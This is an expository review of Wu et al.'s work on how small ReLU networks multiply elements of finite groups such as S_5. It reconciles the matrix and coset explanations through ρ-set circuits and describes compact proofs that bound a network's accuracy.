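# Turning Mechanistic Interpretations into Proofs: Wu et al. on Networks That Compute Group Operations

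## The task, and two explanations that disagreed

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out which algorithm a trained neural network runs by studying its weights. Researchers often study toy problems, where a complete answer seems within reach, and multiplication in a finite group has become a standard one. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2025) returned to this problem in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, after two earlier teams had examined nearly identical networks and reported different algorithms.

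Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi, Jacob Drori and Jason Gross asked what such a network computes and how to check a proposed answer. Their answer is that neurons work in clusters, each built around a finite set of vectors that the group's elements only rearrange, and that this structure explains what both earlier research teams had seen. They tested this explanation by turning it into a compact proof, which guarantees a minimum accuracy for the network and takes less computation to check than running the network on every input. For 45% of the networks they trained, the guaranteed accuracy was at least 95%.

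The paper first appeared in October 2024 as *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations: A Case Study with Group Operations*. In that version, Wu et al. claimed that their description "unifies" the earlier explanations. The third version, from January 2025, has the current title and the more modest claim that the work is "a step towards unifying" them. The machine learning conference ICLR published the paper under that title in 2025.

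### Permutations, cosets and matrices

A group is a set with a rule for combining any two of its elements into a third. The rule must be associative, so that (ab)c equals a(bc). One element, the identity e, must leave every element unchanged when combined with it, and every element a must have an inverse a⁻¹ that combines with it to give e. The six ways of rearranging three objects form a group, S_3, and the 120 ways of rearranging five objects form S_5, the main example in all the work discussed here. The product xy means "carry out x, then y", and the order matters. Swapping the objects in places 1 and 2, then those in places 2 and 3, moves the first object to place 3. Making the same swaps in the opposite order moves it to place 2.

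A subgroup is a part of a group that is a group in its own right. For example, the rearrangements that leave place 3 alone form a subgroup, H_3. It has two elements in S_3 (do nothing, or swap places 1 and 2) and 24 in S_5, where the other four objects can be put in any order.

Multiplying every element of a subgroup H by a fixed element g gives a coset, which is a left coset gH if g is on the left and a right coset Hg if g is on the right. The left cosets of H divide the group into non-overlapping sets of equal size, and so do the right cosets. A right coset of H_3 contains all the permutations that send the object at place 3 to the same destination, because an element of H_3 leaves that object in place and g then moves it. A left coset contains all the permutations that bring an object to place 3 from the same starting place. In S_3, H_3 has three left cosets and three right cosets, each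 containing two permutations. H_3 itself is both a left and a right coset, but the other two left cosets differ from the other two right cosets.

Conjugating a subgroup H by g means forming gHg⁻¹, which relabels the places. If g swaps places 1 and 3, conjugating H_3 gives H_1, the permutations that leave place 1 alone. Conjugate subgroups can share a coset. In S_5, the 24 permutations that send the object at place 1 to place 5 form both a right coset of H_1 and a left coset of H_5.

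A representation ρ translates a group into matrices. It assigns a square matrix ρ(g) to every element g in such a way that ρ(x)ρ(y) = ρ(xy), so that multiplying matrices reproduces multiplication in the group. For S_5 the obvious choice is the set of 5×5 permutation matrices, which have a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. These matrices turn out to be larger than they need to be. Every one of them leaves the vector (1,1,1,1,1) unchanged, and every one of them turns a vector whose entries sum to zero into another such vector. The representation therefore splits into a block of dimension one, on which nothing ever happens, and a block of dimension four. No further split is possible, which makes the larger block an irreducible representation, or irrep: the standard irrep of S_5. (The same construction for S_3 gives 2×2 matrices, the rotations and reflections of an equilateral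 triangle.)

S_5 has seven irreps, of dimensions 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6, whose squares add up to 120, the size of the group. One of the one-dimensional irreps is trivial and assigns 1 to every permutation. The other is the sign irrep, which assigns +1 to a permutation made of an even number of swaps and −1 to one made of an odd number. The even permutations form a subgroup, A_5, whose two cosets are the even permutations and the odd ones.

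The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries. For a permutation matrix, this is the number of objects that the permutation leaves in place. In the standard irrep, the trace is one less than that number, so it is 4 for the identity, 2 for a single swap, and −1 for a permutation that moves every object.

### The network

The network receives two group elements, x and y, and must output their product. For S_5, there are 14,400 possible input pairs and 120 possible outputs. The architecture comes from *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023). Each of the two inputs has its own embedding, a list of 256 learned numbers. Each of the 128 neurons in the hidden layer computes a weighted sum of the numbers in both lists and applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The output layer uses the 128 results to compute a score for each possible product, and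 the network outputs the one with the highest score.

Nothing nonlinear stands between the embeddings and the hidden layer, so one can fold the two together and describe neuron i by three functions on the group. The left input weights w_l^i(x) give the neuron's response to the first element, the right input weights w_r^i(y) its response to the second, and the output weights w_u^i(z) the amount by which its activity raises or lowers the score of candidate z. With a bias w_b(z) for each candidate, the score is

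f(z | x, y) = w_b(z) + Σ_i w_u^i(z) · ReLU[ w_l^i(x) + w_r^i(y) ]

With S_5 and 128 neurons, the network has 46,080 weights and 120 biases. Chughtai and colleagues trained on 40% of the multiplication table, as Wu and colleagues did later. The networks show grokking. They fit the training pairs early on but fail on the rest until much later, when they quite abruptly learn to answer those too.

### The matrix account

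Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network multiplies group elements using matrices. It looks up ρ(x) and ρ(y) for some irrep ρ, multiplies them to get ρ(xy), and gives each candidate z the score tr ρ(xyz⁻¹). The trace of a d-dimensional real representation is never larger than d, and it reaches d only when the matrix is the identity. When z = xy, xyz⁻¹ is the identity of the group, so no candidate can score higher than the right one. With the standard irrep, no other candidate can tie with it, because different permutations have different matrices. Ties do occur with the sign irrep, which only separates even candidates from odd ones. A network can add the scores from several irreps, since each score is at its maximum at the right answer. The proposal generalizes an algorithm that Neel Nanda and others had found for addition modulo 113, where the matrices are rotations and multiplying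 them adds their angles.

In the main S_5 network, the scores correlated with the traces of only two irreps, the standard one (0.767) and the sign (0.509). Together the traces explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores, and keeping only those two patterns cut the network's loss, its average penalty for putting too little confidence in the right answer, by 70%. The input weights occupied only 17 of a possible 120 dimensions, sixteen for the entries of a 4×4 matrix and one for the sign. Of the 128 neurons, 119 used the standard irrep, seven used the sign irrep and two were never active.

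Wu and colleagues call this property irrep sparsity, meaning that a neuron's weights are a linear combination of the matrix entries of a single irrep. Chughtai and colleagues found the same kind of structure in networks trained on seven groups, although the irreps varied with the random seed. He, Wang and colleagues have since proved a version of it in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026). Their network uses a squaring function instead of the ReLU and is trained on the complete multiplication table. They show that under an idealized form of gradient descent, each neuron converges with probability one to a single irrep and its complex conjugate.

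The middle step is hard to explain because multiplying matrices requires products of their entries, and it is hard to see how neurons produce these by adding a number that depends on x to a number that depends on y and clipping the result. In one dimension, two neurons are enough. If s and t are each +1 or −1, then ReLU(s + t) + ReLU(−s − t) = |s + t| = 1 + st, which gives the product of the two signs. For 4×4 matrices, Chughtai and colleagues reported measurements but no mechanism. They found ρ(xy) in the outputs of the standard neurons, where it explained 11.3% of the variance, compared with 39.6% for ρ(x) and 37.1% for ρ(y). None of these explained a further 12.1%, which they suggested was a by-product of multiplying with a single ReLU. Deleting the ρ(xy) component raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, worse than the 4.79 that uniform guessing would give.

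That dramatic effect shows less than it seems to about how the network computes its answer. Suppose that all of a network's output weights come from the standard irrep. The scores of the 120 candidates then average to zero on every input, and an accurate network must score the right candidate above that average. It can do so only if the neurons' outputs correlate with ρ(xy). An accurate network must therefore contain and depend on some component of this kind, however it computes that component. Wu and colleagues say that irrep sparsity leaves the ReLUs as black boxes.

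### The coset account

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same architecture on S_5 and S_6 and reached a different explanation. They saw in histograms of individual neurons' pre-ReLU inputs that the values cluster. A neuron's left input weights take only a few distinct values, each shared by all members of a coset of some subgroup, and its right input weights follow the same pattern for a conjugate subgroup. This property is called coset concentration.

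Their worked example of how a network could multiply with it uses a neuron that pairs H_1 on the left with H_5 on the right. The left response depends only on j, the place to which x sends the object at place 1, and equals 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 for j = 1 to 5. The right response depends only on k, the place from which y brings an object to place 5, and equals −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 for k = 1 to 5. The sum is 2(k − j), which is zero exactly when j = k. Then x moves the object at place 1 to place j and y moves it on to place 5, so the sum is zero exactly when xy lies in the coset that H_1 and H_5 share.

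The ReLU then discards part of this information. Of the 25 combinations of j and k, five give zero, ten give a positive number, and ten give a negative number, which the ReLU turns into zero. An output of zero therefore leaves open whether the product sends place 1 to place 5, while a positive output shows that it does not. A partner neuron with all its signs reversed is active in the ten cases where the first neuron's input is negative. When either neuron is active, the output weights lower the scores of the 24 candidates in the shared coset relative to the rest. There are 25 such pairs of subgroups, one for each statement "place i goes to place j", and ruling out all the false statements leaves a single permutation. The networks also use other subgroups, including one of order 20, and for A_5 the scheme reduces to the comparison of signs.

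To see how common the pattern was, Stander and colleagues added up the variance of a neuron's responses within each coset and divided by its overall variance. They computed this ratio for every subgroup (S_5 has 156) and kept the smallest. Across 128 networks trained on S_5 and 100 on S_6, more than 99.2% of neurons had a ratio below 1, and the vast majority of those ratios were below one millionth. Removing the neurons with a ratio of 1 or more left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S_5 networks, and the other two fell to 99% and 98%. The output weights also fit the pattern, with an average correlation of 81.4% between neurons concentrated on the same coset and −0.2% between neurons that shared only a conjugacy class of subgroups.

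Stander and colleagues also argued against the matrix account. Apart from the sign irrep, they found no evidence of matrices in the embeddings or of matrix multiplication in the hidden layer. They explained the correlation between scores and traces as a side effect of counting cosets. For the standard irrep, the trace of ρ(xyz⁻¹) is the number of places that xyz⁻¹ leaves unchanged, minus one. That number equals the number of places whose objects xy and z send to the same destination, and each such place corresponds to one coset, of the form "place i goes to place j", that contains both xy and z. A network that multiplies matrices and takes the trace will therefore produce the same scores, up to a constant, as a network that counts shared cosets. The match between scores and traces looked like the strongest evidence for the matrix account, but it can't show which explanation is correct.

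The coset account also has gaps. Coset concentration determines which weights are equal but not what their values are. In the worked example, the cancellation would succeed with any five distinct numbers on the left and their negatives on the right. The values still matter, because the neuron and its partner push against a wrong coset with a strength of 2|k − j|, which ranges from 2 to 8 depending on the input, and whether the right candidate scores highest depends on how such pushes add up over the whole network. Wu and colleagues worked out conditions under which coset concentration would guarantee perfect accuracy. Each neuron's output weights would have to be equal for all the candidates outside its coset and lower for those inside, there would have to be enough active neurons to isolate every element, and the bias would have to be zero. Stander and colleagues had not examined how far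 their networks meet these conditions. Their description leaves out the bias, which Wu and colleagues found to be large in practice.

Later writers have not settled on one account. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treat the coset work as refuting the claim that the matrix algorithm is universal. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, still describes the networks as computing products using a subset of the group's irreducible representations.

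### Interventions on the network

Because more than one theory can fit the same observations, Stander and colleagues tested the coset account by altering their 128 S_5 networks. Accuracy changed as the account predicted for every type of alteration. The left and right embeddings encode different kinds of coset, so swapping them should ruin the network. Reversing the sign of one input should destroy the cancellation to zero, while reversing both should preserve it. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value should improve accuracy, since a single neuron would then respond to every nonzero sum without a partner. Noise that shifts the sums upwards should do more damage than noise that shifts them downwards, because it activates neurons that should be inactive.

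Wu and colleagues then ran the same interventions on 128 networks trained to add modulo 53. The size of a subgroup always divides the size of the group, and 53 is prime, so the only subgroups are zero by itself and the whole group. Their cosets are single numbers and the whole group. These networks have no other cosets to detect, so the coset account cannot be true of them.

| Change to the network | Accuracy, addition mod 53 | Loss, addition mod 53 | Accuracy, S_5 | Loss, S_5 |
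|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.55% | 0.0711 | 99.99% | 0.00000197 |
| Sign of left input reversed | 0% | 17.2 | 0% | 22.39 |
| Absolute value instead of ReLU | 99.88% | 0.0045 | 100% | 3.69 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Noise with mean +1, variance 1 | 49.80% | 1.79 | 88% | 0.029 |
| Noise with mean −1, variance 1 | 83.17% | 0.780 | 98% | 0.0021 |

The S_5 columns are the original results of Stander and colleagues. Wu and colleagues label the last row N(1, −1), swapping the two numbers in the original table's N(−1, 1). Read literally, their label is a normal distribution with a negative variance. Among the remaining interventions, exchanging the embeddings reduced accuracy to 3.85% for addition and 1% for S_5, while reversing both signs left it at 99.69% and 100%. Every effect has the same direction in both cases, but the sizes differ, partly because Wu and colleagues trained for fewer steps and started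 from a higher loss.

In S_5 the order of multiplication matters, so exchanging the embeddings of the two inputs would break any algorithm. Order doesn't matter in addition, but the network has learned separate weights for its two inputs, so the exchange breaks it too. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value had looked like the most telling case, and Stander and colleagues called its effect a very strange property that the matrix account does not predict. Wu and colleagues give a simpler explanation. ReLU(t) equals t/2 + |t|/2, and in the circuits they describe, the t/2 terms cancel when summed over the neurons. Substituting |t| therefore roughly doubles what the neurons contribute to the scores. If a network already ranks the right answer first, larger scores raise its confidence and lower its loss, whether or not it uses cosets.

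The success of the interventions supports the coset account much less than a single contrary result would have undermined it, because networks that cannot be using cosets pass the same tests.

McCracken and colleagues complicate the comparison by arguing that networks trained on modular addition use something close to cosets even when the modulus is prime. They prove that a neuron whose weights trace out a sine wave is active only on an "approximate coset", a run of numbers separated by equal steps, such as c − d, c and c + d. Exact cosets are then a special case, and the circuits in the permutation networks would be related to those in the addition networks. If that is right, the agreement between the two halves of the table is less of a coincidence than Wu and colleagues make it seem. But it still doesn't support the coset account as Stander and colleagues stated it, in which members of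 a coset produce equal responses and the right pairs cancel to zero. The interventions led to the same conclusion on networks where that exact equality is impossible.

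## Finding the algorithm in the weights

Because the interventions could not separate the rival explanations, Wu and colleagues went back to the weights. Irrep sparsity does not determine which linear combination of the entries of ρ(x) a neuron uses. For the standard irrep of S_5, each of a neuron's three weight functions could in principle have any 16 coefficients. Wu and colleagues found that the learned coefficients are much more constrained than this, and that their pattern explains what the ReLUs do.

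### From weights to vectors

The search begins by assigning each neuron to an irrep. In an irrep of dimension d, each of the d² matrix entries is a function on the group, which for S_5 means a list of 120 numbers. These lists span a subspace, and the subspaces of different irreps are at right angles to each other, so one can measure how much of a neuron's weights lies in each. If one subspace accounts for more than about 90% of the variance of the left, right and output weights, the neuron belongs to that irrep. Least-squares regression then finds three d×d coefficient matrices A, B and C for the neuron, such that

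w_l(x) ≈ tr(ρ(x)A),  w_r(y) ≈ tr(ρ(y)B),  w_u(z) ≈ tr(ρ(z)C)

For the standard irrep, each regression fits 16 coefficients to 120 data points. The remaining steps look for structure in the three matrices.

The output matrix C was close to a positive multiple of the product BA. Wu and colleagues guessed this relation from an earlier analysis of modular addition. To check it, they scaled the three matrices to the same size and measured how much of C the product failed to reproduce.

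Each matrix also has a rank close to one, which means that it is nearly a column vector multiplied by a row vector. The check here is whether the largest principal component of the matrix accounts for almost all of its variance. A is then a column a times a row b, and B is a column c times a row d, with A and B about equal in size. Within each neuron, a and d are nearly identical. The traces now reduce to dot products, and the neuron's contribution to the score of candidate z is a positive multiple of

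[b · ρ(z)c] × ReLU[ b · ρ(x)a + a · ρ(y)c ]

Three vectors therefore describe a neuron. For the standard irrep they contain 12 numbers, compared with the 360 weights that the neuron started with.

Wu and colleagues found that, up to scale, a is nearly the same in all neurons assigned to the same irrep. When scaled to length one, the a vectors of any two such neurons have a dot product close to 1. They call this shared vector the projection vector. The vectors b and c differ between neurons, but a clustering algorithm sorts them into a few tight groups, and one can replace each vector with its group's average. This is the most fragile step in the automated version of the procedure. Each c is the negative of one of the b vectors, so one can write c = −b′, where b′ comes from the same set as b.

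Every ordered pair (b, b′) occurs, including pairs where b and b′ are the same vector. Several neurons may share a pair, but the combined strength of the neurons for each pair is the same. Sometimes the vectors of one irrep form more than one set, and then every ordered pair within each set occurs.

The last check multiplies each b by each matrix ρ(x). The result is always close to a member of the set, so the matrices permute the vectors. Wu and colleagues call such a finite set a ρ-set.

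The standard irrep of S_5 is the simplest example. Permutation matrices shuffle the five basis vectors of five-dimensional space, (1,0,0,0,0) and so on. Subtracting each vector's component along (1,1,1,1,1) leaves five vectors in the four-dimensional space on which the standard irrep acts, and the group shuffles these in the same way. The angle between any two of them is about 104.5°. Such sets are easier to picture in three dimensions. Wu and colleagues extracted the corners of a tetrahedron for S_4 and the corners of an icosahedron for A_5 from the weights of trained networks.

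### The circuit and its symmetry

The neurons that share a ρ-set form a ρ-set circuit. Adding up their contributions gives, up to an overall strength,

f(z | x, y) = −Σ [b · ρ(z)b′] × ReLU[ b · ρ(x)a − a · ρ(y)b′ ]

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs (b, b′). With five vectors this takes 25 neurons, which have 9,000 weights between them. Once the irrep is fixed, so are the five directions, and the function that the circuit computes depends on only four numbers: the entries of a, scaled by the overall strength.

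A change of variables shows why the formula multiplies group elements. The matrices of the irrep are rotations and reflections, so moving one from one side of a dot product to the other replaces it with its inverse. Let p = ρ(x⁻¹)b and q = ρ(y)b′. Then

b · ρ(x)a = p · a

a · ρ(y)b′ = a · q

b · ρ(z)b′ = ρ(x)p · ρ(z)ρ(y⁻¹)q = p · ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)q

Because ρ(x⁻¹) and ρ(y) only permute the ρ-set, p and q run through all ordered pairs when b and b′ do, and the sum becomes

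f(z | x, y) = −Σ [p · ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)q] × ReLU[ a · (p − q) ]

The inputs x and y no longer appear inside the ReLU. They affect the score of a candidate z only through the combination x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which is the identity exactly when z = xy. This property is called bi-equivariance. Equivalently, replacing x by gx and y by yh gives the candidate gzh the score that z had before.

The derivation depends on both regularities between neurons. If a varied from pair to pair, the ReLU would still depend on x and y after the substitution. If some pairs were missing, the new sum would have different gaps for different inputs.

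For S_5, a network computes 120 scores for each of 14,400 input pairs, or 1,728,000 scores in total. If the network is bi-equivariant, these scores take at most 120 different values, one for each possible value of x⁻¹zy⁻¹. It also has the same margin on every input, so if it is correct on one input, it is correct on all of them. The architecture doesn't impose this symmetry, and trained networks have it only approximately.

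Wu and colleagues offer a heuristic explanation for why training would produce a shared projection vector a. When weight decay, the penalty on large weights, is very small, training with the usual loss tends towards the solution that makes the smallest margin as large as possible. Depen Morwani and others had shown that, for networks with quadratic activations, margins must be uniform in that solution, and a shared a is one way to make them uniform.

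The score is highest when x⁻¹zy⁻¹ is the identity. Each term subtracts a dot product multiplied by a weight, ReLU[a · (p − q)], which is never negative and is zero when p = q. At the identity, the dot product is p · q, which is largest when p = q, so the largest dot products have a weight of zero. Other group elements can produce large dot products for pairs with positive weights, which lowers the score.

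For the sign irrep, two neurons replace the double sum, using the trick for multiplying signs described earlier. They compute ReLU[ρ(x) − ρ(y)] and ReLU[ρ(y) − ρ(x)], each with output weight −ρ(z). The bias adds ρ(z) to cancel an unwanted −ρ(z) term, which leaves a score of ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹).

### A worked example with three objects

This example uses S_3 and hand-picked numbers, not a trained network. The ρ-set consists of three vectors that point to the corners of a triangle, b_1 = (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), b_2 = (−1/3, 2/3, −1/3) and b_3 = (−1/3, −1/3, 2/3). With three vectors in the ρ-set, the circuit has nine neurons. The projection vector is a = (1, 0, −1), and its dot products with b_1, b_2 and b_3 equal its own entries, 1, 0 and −1.

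Write g for x⁻¹zy⁻¹, and g(j) for the place from which g brings an object to place j. Then ρ(g)b_j is b_g(j), and the dot product b_i · ρ(g)b_j is 2/3 if i = g(j) and −1/3 otherwise. The weights ReLU[a_i − a_j] add up to 4 over all nine pairs, so the −1/3 that every pair contributes gives a constant of 4/3. What remains is

score = 4/3 − Σ_j ReLU[ a_g(j) − a_j ]

We can think of the entries of a as the heights of the three places. The sum is then the total distance that g moves objects down.

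| g = x⁻¹zy⁻¹ | Total downward movement | Score | Trace of ρ(g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity (z is correct) | 0 | 4/3 | 2 |
| Swap places 1 and 2 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Swap places 2 and 3 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Swap places 1 and 3 | 2 | −2/3 | 0 |
| Either rotation of all three | 2 | −2/3 | −1 |

The correct answer scores 1 higher than the next best, whatever x and y are. Every other permutation must move at least one object down, because the three objects are at different heights and if one moves up, another must move down.

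The same reasoning works for any number of objects and any a, and it is the core of a lemma that Wu and colleagues prove. The downward movement is never negative and is zero at the identity, so no candidate can score higher than the correct one. A wrong candidate can still tie with it. With a = (1, 1, −2), for example, swapping places 1 and 2 gives zero downward movement. For the standard irrep, the margin of a single circuit is the smallest gap between two entries of a.

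The lemma covers an irrep only if the permutation representation of the group on some set of n objects splits into that irrep and a remainder on which the group does nothing. This happens, for example, when S_5 permutes five objects. Among the irreps of S_5 with more than one dimension, only the standard one (with five vectors) and one of the five-dimensional ones (with six vectors) meet this condition. For the others, the circuit may well give the correct answer the highest score, but the lemma does not prove it.

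The last column of the table gives the scores that the matrix account predicts. The trace is the same for all three swaps, while the circuit's score depends on which places each one exchanges. Yet the two have a correlation of 0.89 across the six elements, so a researcher who looked only for traces in this circuit would find a good match, much as Chughtai and colleagues did in their network. Both are linear functions of the matrix ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹) and differ only in how they weight its entries.

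### How the earlier accounts fit together

The neuron in the coset account's worked example, which pairs H_1 with H_5, is one neuron of a ρ-set circuit. If b_1 and b_5 come from the five-vector set for S_5 and a = (4, 2, 0, −2, −4), the left weight b_1 · ρ(x)a and the right weight −a · ρ(y)b_5 take exactly the values in that example.

The circuit also specifies two things that the coset account left open. The values on the cosets are the entries of a, which all 25 neurons share, and the output weights follow from the same two vectors as the input weights. The circuit doesn't need the sign-reversed partners from the earlier example. If a ReLU silences the neuron that would have penalized a wrong candidate, another neuron in the circuit will penalize it, because every wrong candidate involves some downward movement.

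Wu and colleagues call a function on the group a projected ρ-set if it has the form a · ρ(g)b, where b belongs to a ρ-set and some group element other than the identity leaves b unchanged. Any such function is irrep-sparse, because a · ρ(g)b is a linear combination of the entries of ρ(g). It is also coset-concentrated, because the elements that leave b unchanged form a subgroup, called the stabilizer of b, and ρ(g)b is the same vector for every g in a given left coset of that subgroup. Different vectors in one ρ-set have conjugate stabilizers, which is why Stander and colleagues found conjugate subgroups on the two sides of a neuron.

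Conversely, a function that is both irrep-sparse and coset-concentrated must be a projected ρ-set. Suppose a function is constant on the left cosets of a subgroup H. The group permutes these cosets, so it can be represented by permutation matrices. The function's value at g depends only on where g sends the coset H. Splitting the permutation matrices into irreps splits the function into a sum with one part for each irrep. If the function is irrep-sparse, only one part is nonzero, and it has the form a · ρ(g)b, where b is the projection of a basis vector. The projected basis vectors form the ρ-set.

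Neither irrep sparsity nor coset concentration is enough on its own. The trace of the standard irrep is irrep-sparse, but it reaches its maximum only at the identity, so it cannot be constant on the cosets of any nontrivial subgroup. Now take the function that equals 1 when g sends place 1 to place 5 and 0 otherwise. It is constant on cosets, but it mixes the standard irrep with a constant term from the trivial irrep. Coset concentration therefore cannot explain why neurons avoid such mixtures.

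For a single neuron's input weights, the new description is logically equivalent to the two old ones combined. Wu and colleagues add an account of how a neuron's input weights relate to its output weights and how different neurons work together.

ρ-sets also account for a puzzle in the earlier results. S_5 has a second four-dimensional irrep, the sign-standard one, whose matrices are those of the standard irrep multiplied by −1 for odd permutations. Chughtai and colleagues found that networks learn it much less often than the standard irrep, although its matrices are no larger. Its smallest ρ-set, however, must contain the negatives of the five vectors as well, since odd permutations reverse them. It has ten vectors, and a complete circuit needs 100 neurons instead of 25, out of the 128 in the hidden layer.

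Wu and colleagues also claim that the size of the smallest ρ-set predicts the order of learning frequencies for all the irreps of S_5. This claim needs rechecking because their numbers for one five-dimensional irrep are inconsistent. They list a smallest set of 12 vectors with a stabilizer of order 12, but a subgroup of that order has only ten cosets in S_5, as another of their tables shows. With ten vectors, this irrep's smallest ρ-set would be the same size as that of the sign-standard irrep.

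### What later theory has proved

He and colleagues have since shown that part of this structure follows from gradient descent. Their theorem establishes that each neuron comes to use a single irrep and that its three coefficient matrices become rank one. It also shows that C becomes proportional to BA, A to BᵀC, and B to CAᵀ, where ᵀ marks a transpose. If A is a column a times a row b, B is c times d, and C is c times b, then BᵀC is proportional to d times b, so a and d are equal up to scale. The theorem yields all the regularities that Wu and colleagues had observed within single neurons, and it extends them to irreps with complex entries, for which the earlier team had only preliminary results. For real irreps, the structure was already in the 2025 paper, although He and colleagues describe it as newly identified.

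The proof uses an approximation for networks whose scores are still small. Under this approximation, the loss separates into one term per neuron, and each neuron's weights move to increase a measure of the match between C and BA. He and colleagues show that every resting point without the rank-one structure is either unstable or reachable only from a set of starting weights with probability zero.

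The neurons do not interact in this approximation, so nothing in it could make them share one projection vector or gather their other vectors into a finite set. For a class of commutative groups, the paper proves that the neurons' angles spread evenly around a circle instead of clustering. It leaves their distribution open for irreps of higher dimension. It proves perfect accuracy only for the same class, and an experiment with a group of 21 elements suggests that the result holds more widely. The shared a in the S_5 networks must come from something that the approximation omits, such as the interaction between neurons later in training, the ReLU or weight decay.

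In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) study networks that multiply a sequence of k group elements, with two elements as the simplest case. The networks have polynomial activations, and the analysis applies in the limit of vanishingly small starting weights. They prove that a neuron improves the network's predictions most by aligning with a single irrep. They then assume, with some experimental support, that neurons stay aligned while the loss falls, and construct weights that reach the lowest loss possible for that irrep.

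The coefficient matrices in this construction have rank one, which Marchetti and colleagues call "essentially, equivalent" to the ρ-set claim. The equivalence holds only for the form of a single neuron. They allow a and b to be any vectors, whereas a ρ-set circuit requires the same a for all neurons and a finite set of b vectors that the group permutes. They build their solution from matrices with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so a changes from neuron to neuron and the irrep need not permute the b vectors. Their solution is also much larger. For two inputs and a four-dimensional irrep, their bound is 768 neurons, compared with 25 for the standard ρ-set circuit. However, the tasks differ slightly, because their network must reproduce the target exactly, while a ρ-set circuit only has to rank the right answer first.

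The matrix account may still describe other kinds of networks. In *Learning words in groups*, Shutman, Louidor and Tessler (2025) replaced the activation function with products of paired neurons. They found that training then produces schemes for multiplying matrices that use fewer scalar multiplications than the standard method, like the one Volker Strassen introduced in 1969.

None of these results proves that training a ReLU network leads to a finite ρ-set or a shared projection vector, so the evidence for both comes from measurements of trained networks. The regularities within neurons are more robust in these measurements too. Wu and colleagues found them in every finite group they examined, whereas the regularities between neurons did not hold in some networks.

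## Turning the explanation into an accuracy guarantee

No trained network matches the ρ-set description exactly. The projection vectors differ slightly from neuron to neuron, and part of the weights fits no pattern. A network might answer correctly because of its ρ-set circuits or because of something the description leaves out, and measuring each regularity separately cannot show which. Wu and colleagues therefore asked how many of a network's answers they could prove correct, given the description and a bound on how far the actual weights deviate from it.

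### Grading an explanation by its proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed grading an explanation of a network by using it to prove a lower bound on the network's performance. A good explanation should yield a tight bound (one close to the true performance) and a compact proof (one that takes little computation to check). These two measures capture what *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) calls accuracy and simplicity. An explanation needs both, since a complete record of the network's calculations would be perfectly accurate but explain nothing.

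Researchers often test an explanation by replacing the parts of the network it treats as unimportant with zeros, averages or random values. A proof in effect replaces them with the worst values they could have, which Gross and colleagues call a "pessimal ablation".

They tried the method on 151 small transformers, the type of network used in language models. Each had learned to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The networks do this by attending most strongly to the largest number and copying it, and they average 99.92% accuracy. Running one of them on all 16.8 million inputs takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. The team wrote 102 proof strategies that use the explanation to different degrees. One uses little more than the fact that the network attends to a single number, so it only has to check sequences with at most three distinct numbers. This strategy needs about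 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer, and guarantees an accuracy of 95.3% on average. Strategies that use the whole explanation need only 2²¹ or 2²² operations, but they guarantee about 70% or less on average.

The shorter proofs needed more understanding of the network. Gross and colleagues estimated that brute force leaves about a billion numbers unexplained, to be checked by enumeration, while the other proofs leave between 4,000 and 16,000. Among proofs of similar length, the bounds tended to be tighter for networks that fitted the explanation more closely. The shorter proofs also save more computation on larger tasks. For sequences of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, while the 95.3% strategy took under two minutes and still guaranteed 88.4% accuracy.

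The shortest proofs gave loose bounds because of what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. How strongly the network attends to each number depends on a product of four matrices. Nearly all of this product follows one simple pattern, and the rest looks like random noise, which doesn't harm the network. Multiplying out the matrices shows that the noise stays small, but this takes too much computation for the shortest proofs. Nobody has a short argument that the noise is harmless, so these proofs bound the noise in each matrix separately and assume that it combines in the worst possible way. In slides for a talk, *Compact Proofs* (Topos Institute, 2024), Gross reported that one measure of this noise had an exact value of about 1.8, while the bound that took the least computation was about 97.

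### Sound verifiers

For the group networks, the central object is a verifier. This is a program that takes the network's weights θ, the group G and an interpretation string π, which states the explanation in machine-readable form, and returns a number V(θ, G, π). Wu and colleagues require the verifier to be sound. If α(θ) is the network's true accuracy, then

V(θ, G, π) ≤ α(θ) for every string π

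whether or not π describes the network correctly. Without this requirement, someone could write "accuracy 100%" into the string, and a trusting verifier would return it.

A sound verifier uses the string only as a suggestion and checks it against the weights. Suppose a network's neurons don't share a projection vector. If the string lists their different vectors, it fails one of the verifier's checks. If it lists a single vector for all of them, it passes that check but describes a network with different weights, and the verifier subtracts the effect of the difference. A false interpretation can lower the guaranteed accuracy, but it can't raise it above the network's true accuracy.

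The clustering step that finds the ρ-sets is unreliable, so Wu and colleagues ran it several times for each network and kept the string that gave the highest bound. Every string gives a valid bound, so the highest one is valid too, whereas choosing the best of several results would bias a statistical test.

Two sound verifiers need no interpretation. One always returns 0, which is a valid lower bound on any network's accuracy and takes no time to compute. The other is brute force, which runs the network on all 14,400 input pairs and returns its exact accuracy. Running only half of the inputs and finding every answer correct proves an accuracy of at least 50% with half the computation. Gross uses this trade-off between computation and the strength of the bound as a baseline, and an explanation has to improve on it to show any understanding.

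The resulting proof consists of the record of the verifier's run on a particular network and a pen-and-paper argument that the verifier's output is a valid bound for any weights. The argument is short and its length is fixed, so the proof's length depends almost entirely on the verifier's running time. One could write the argument in a proof assistant, which would check it mechanically, but Gross and colleagues and Wu and colleagues wrote theirs by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies the difficulty of writing such proofs as the key bottleneck in applying the method to larger models.

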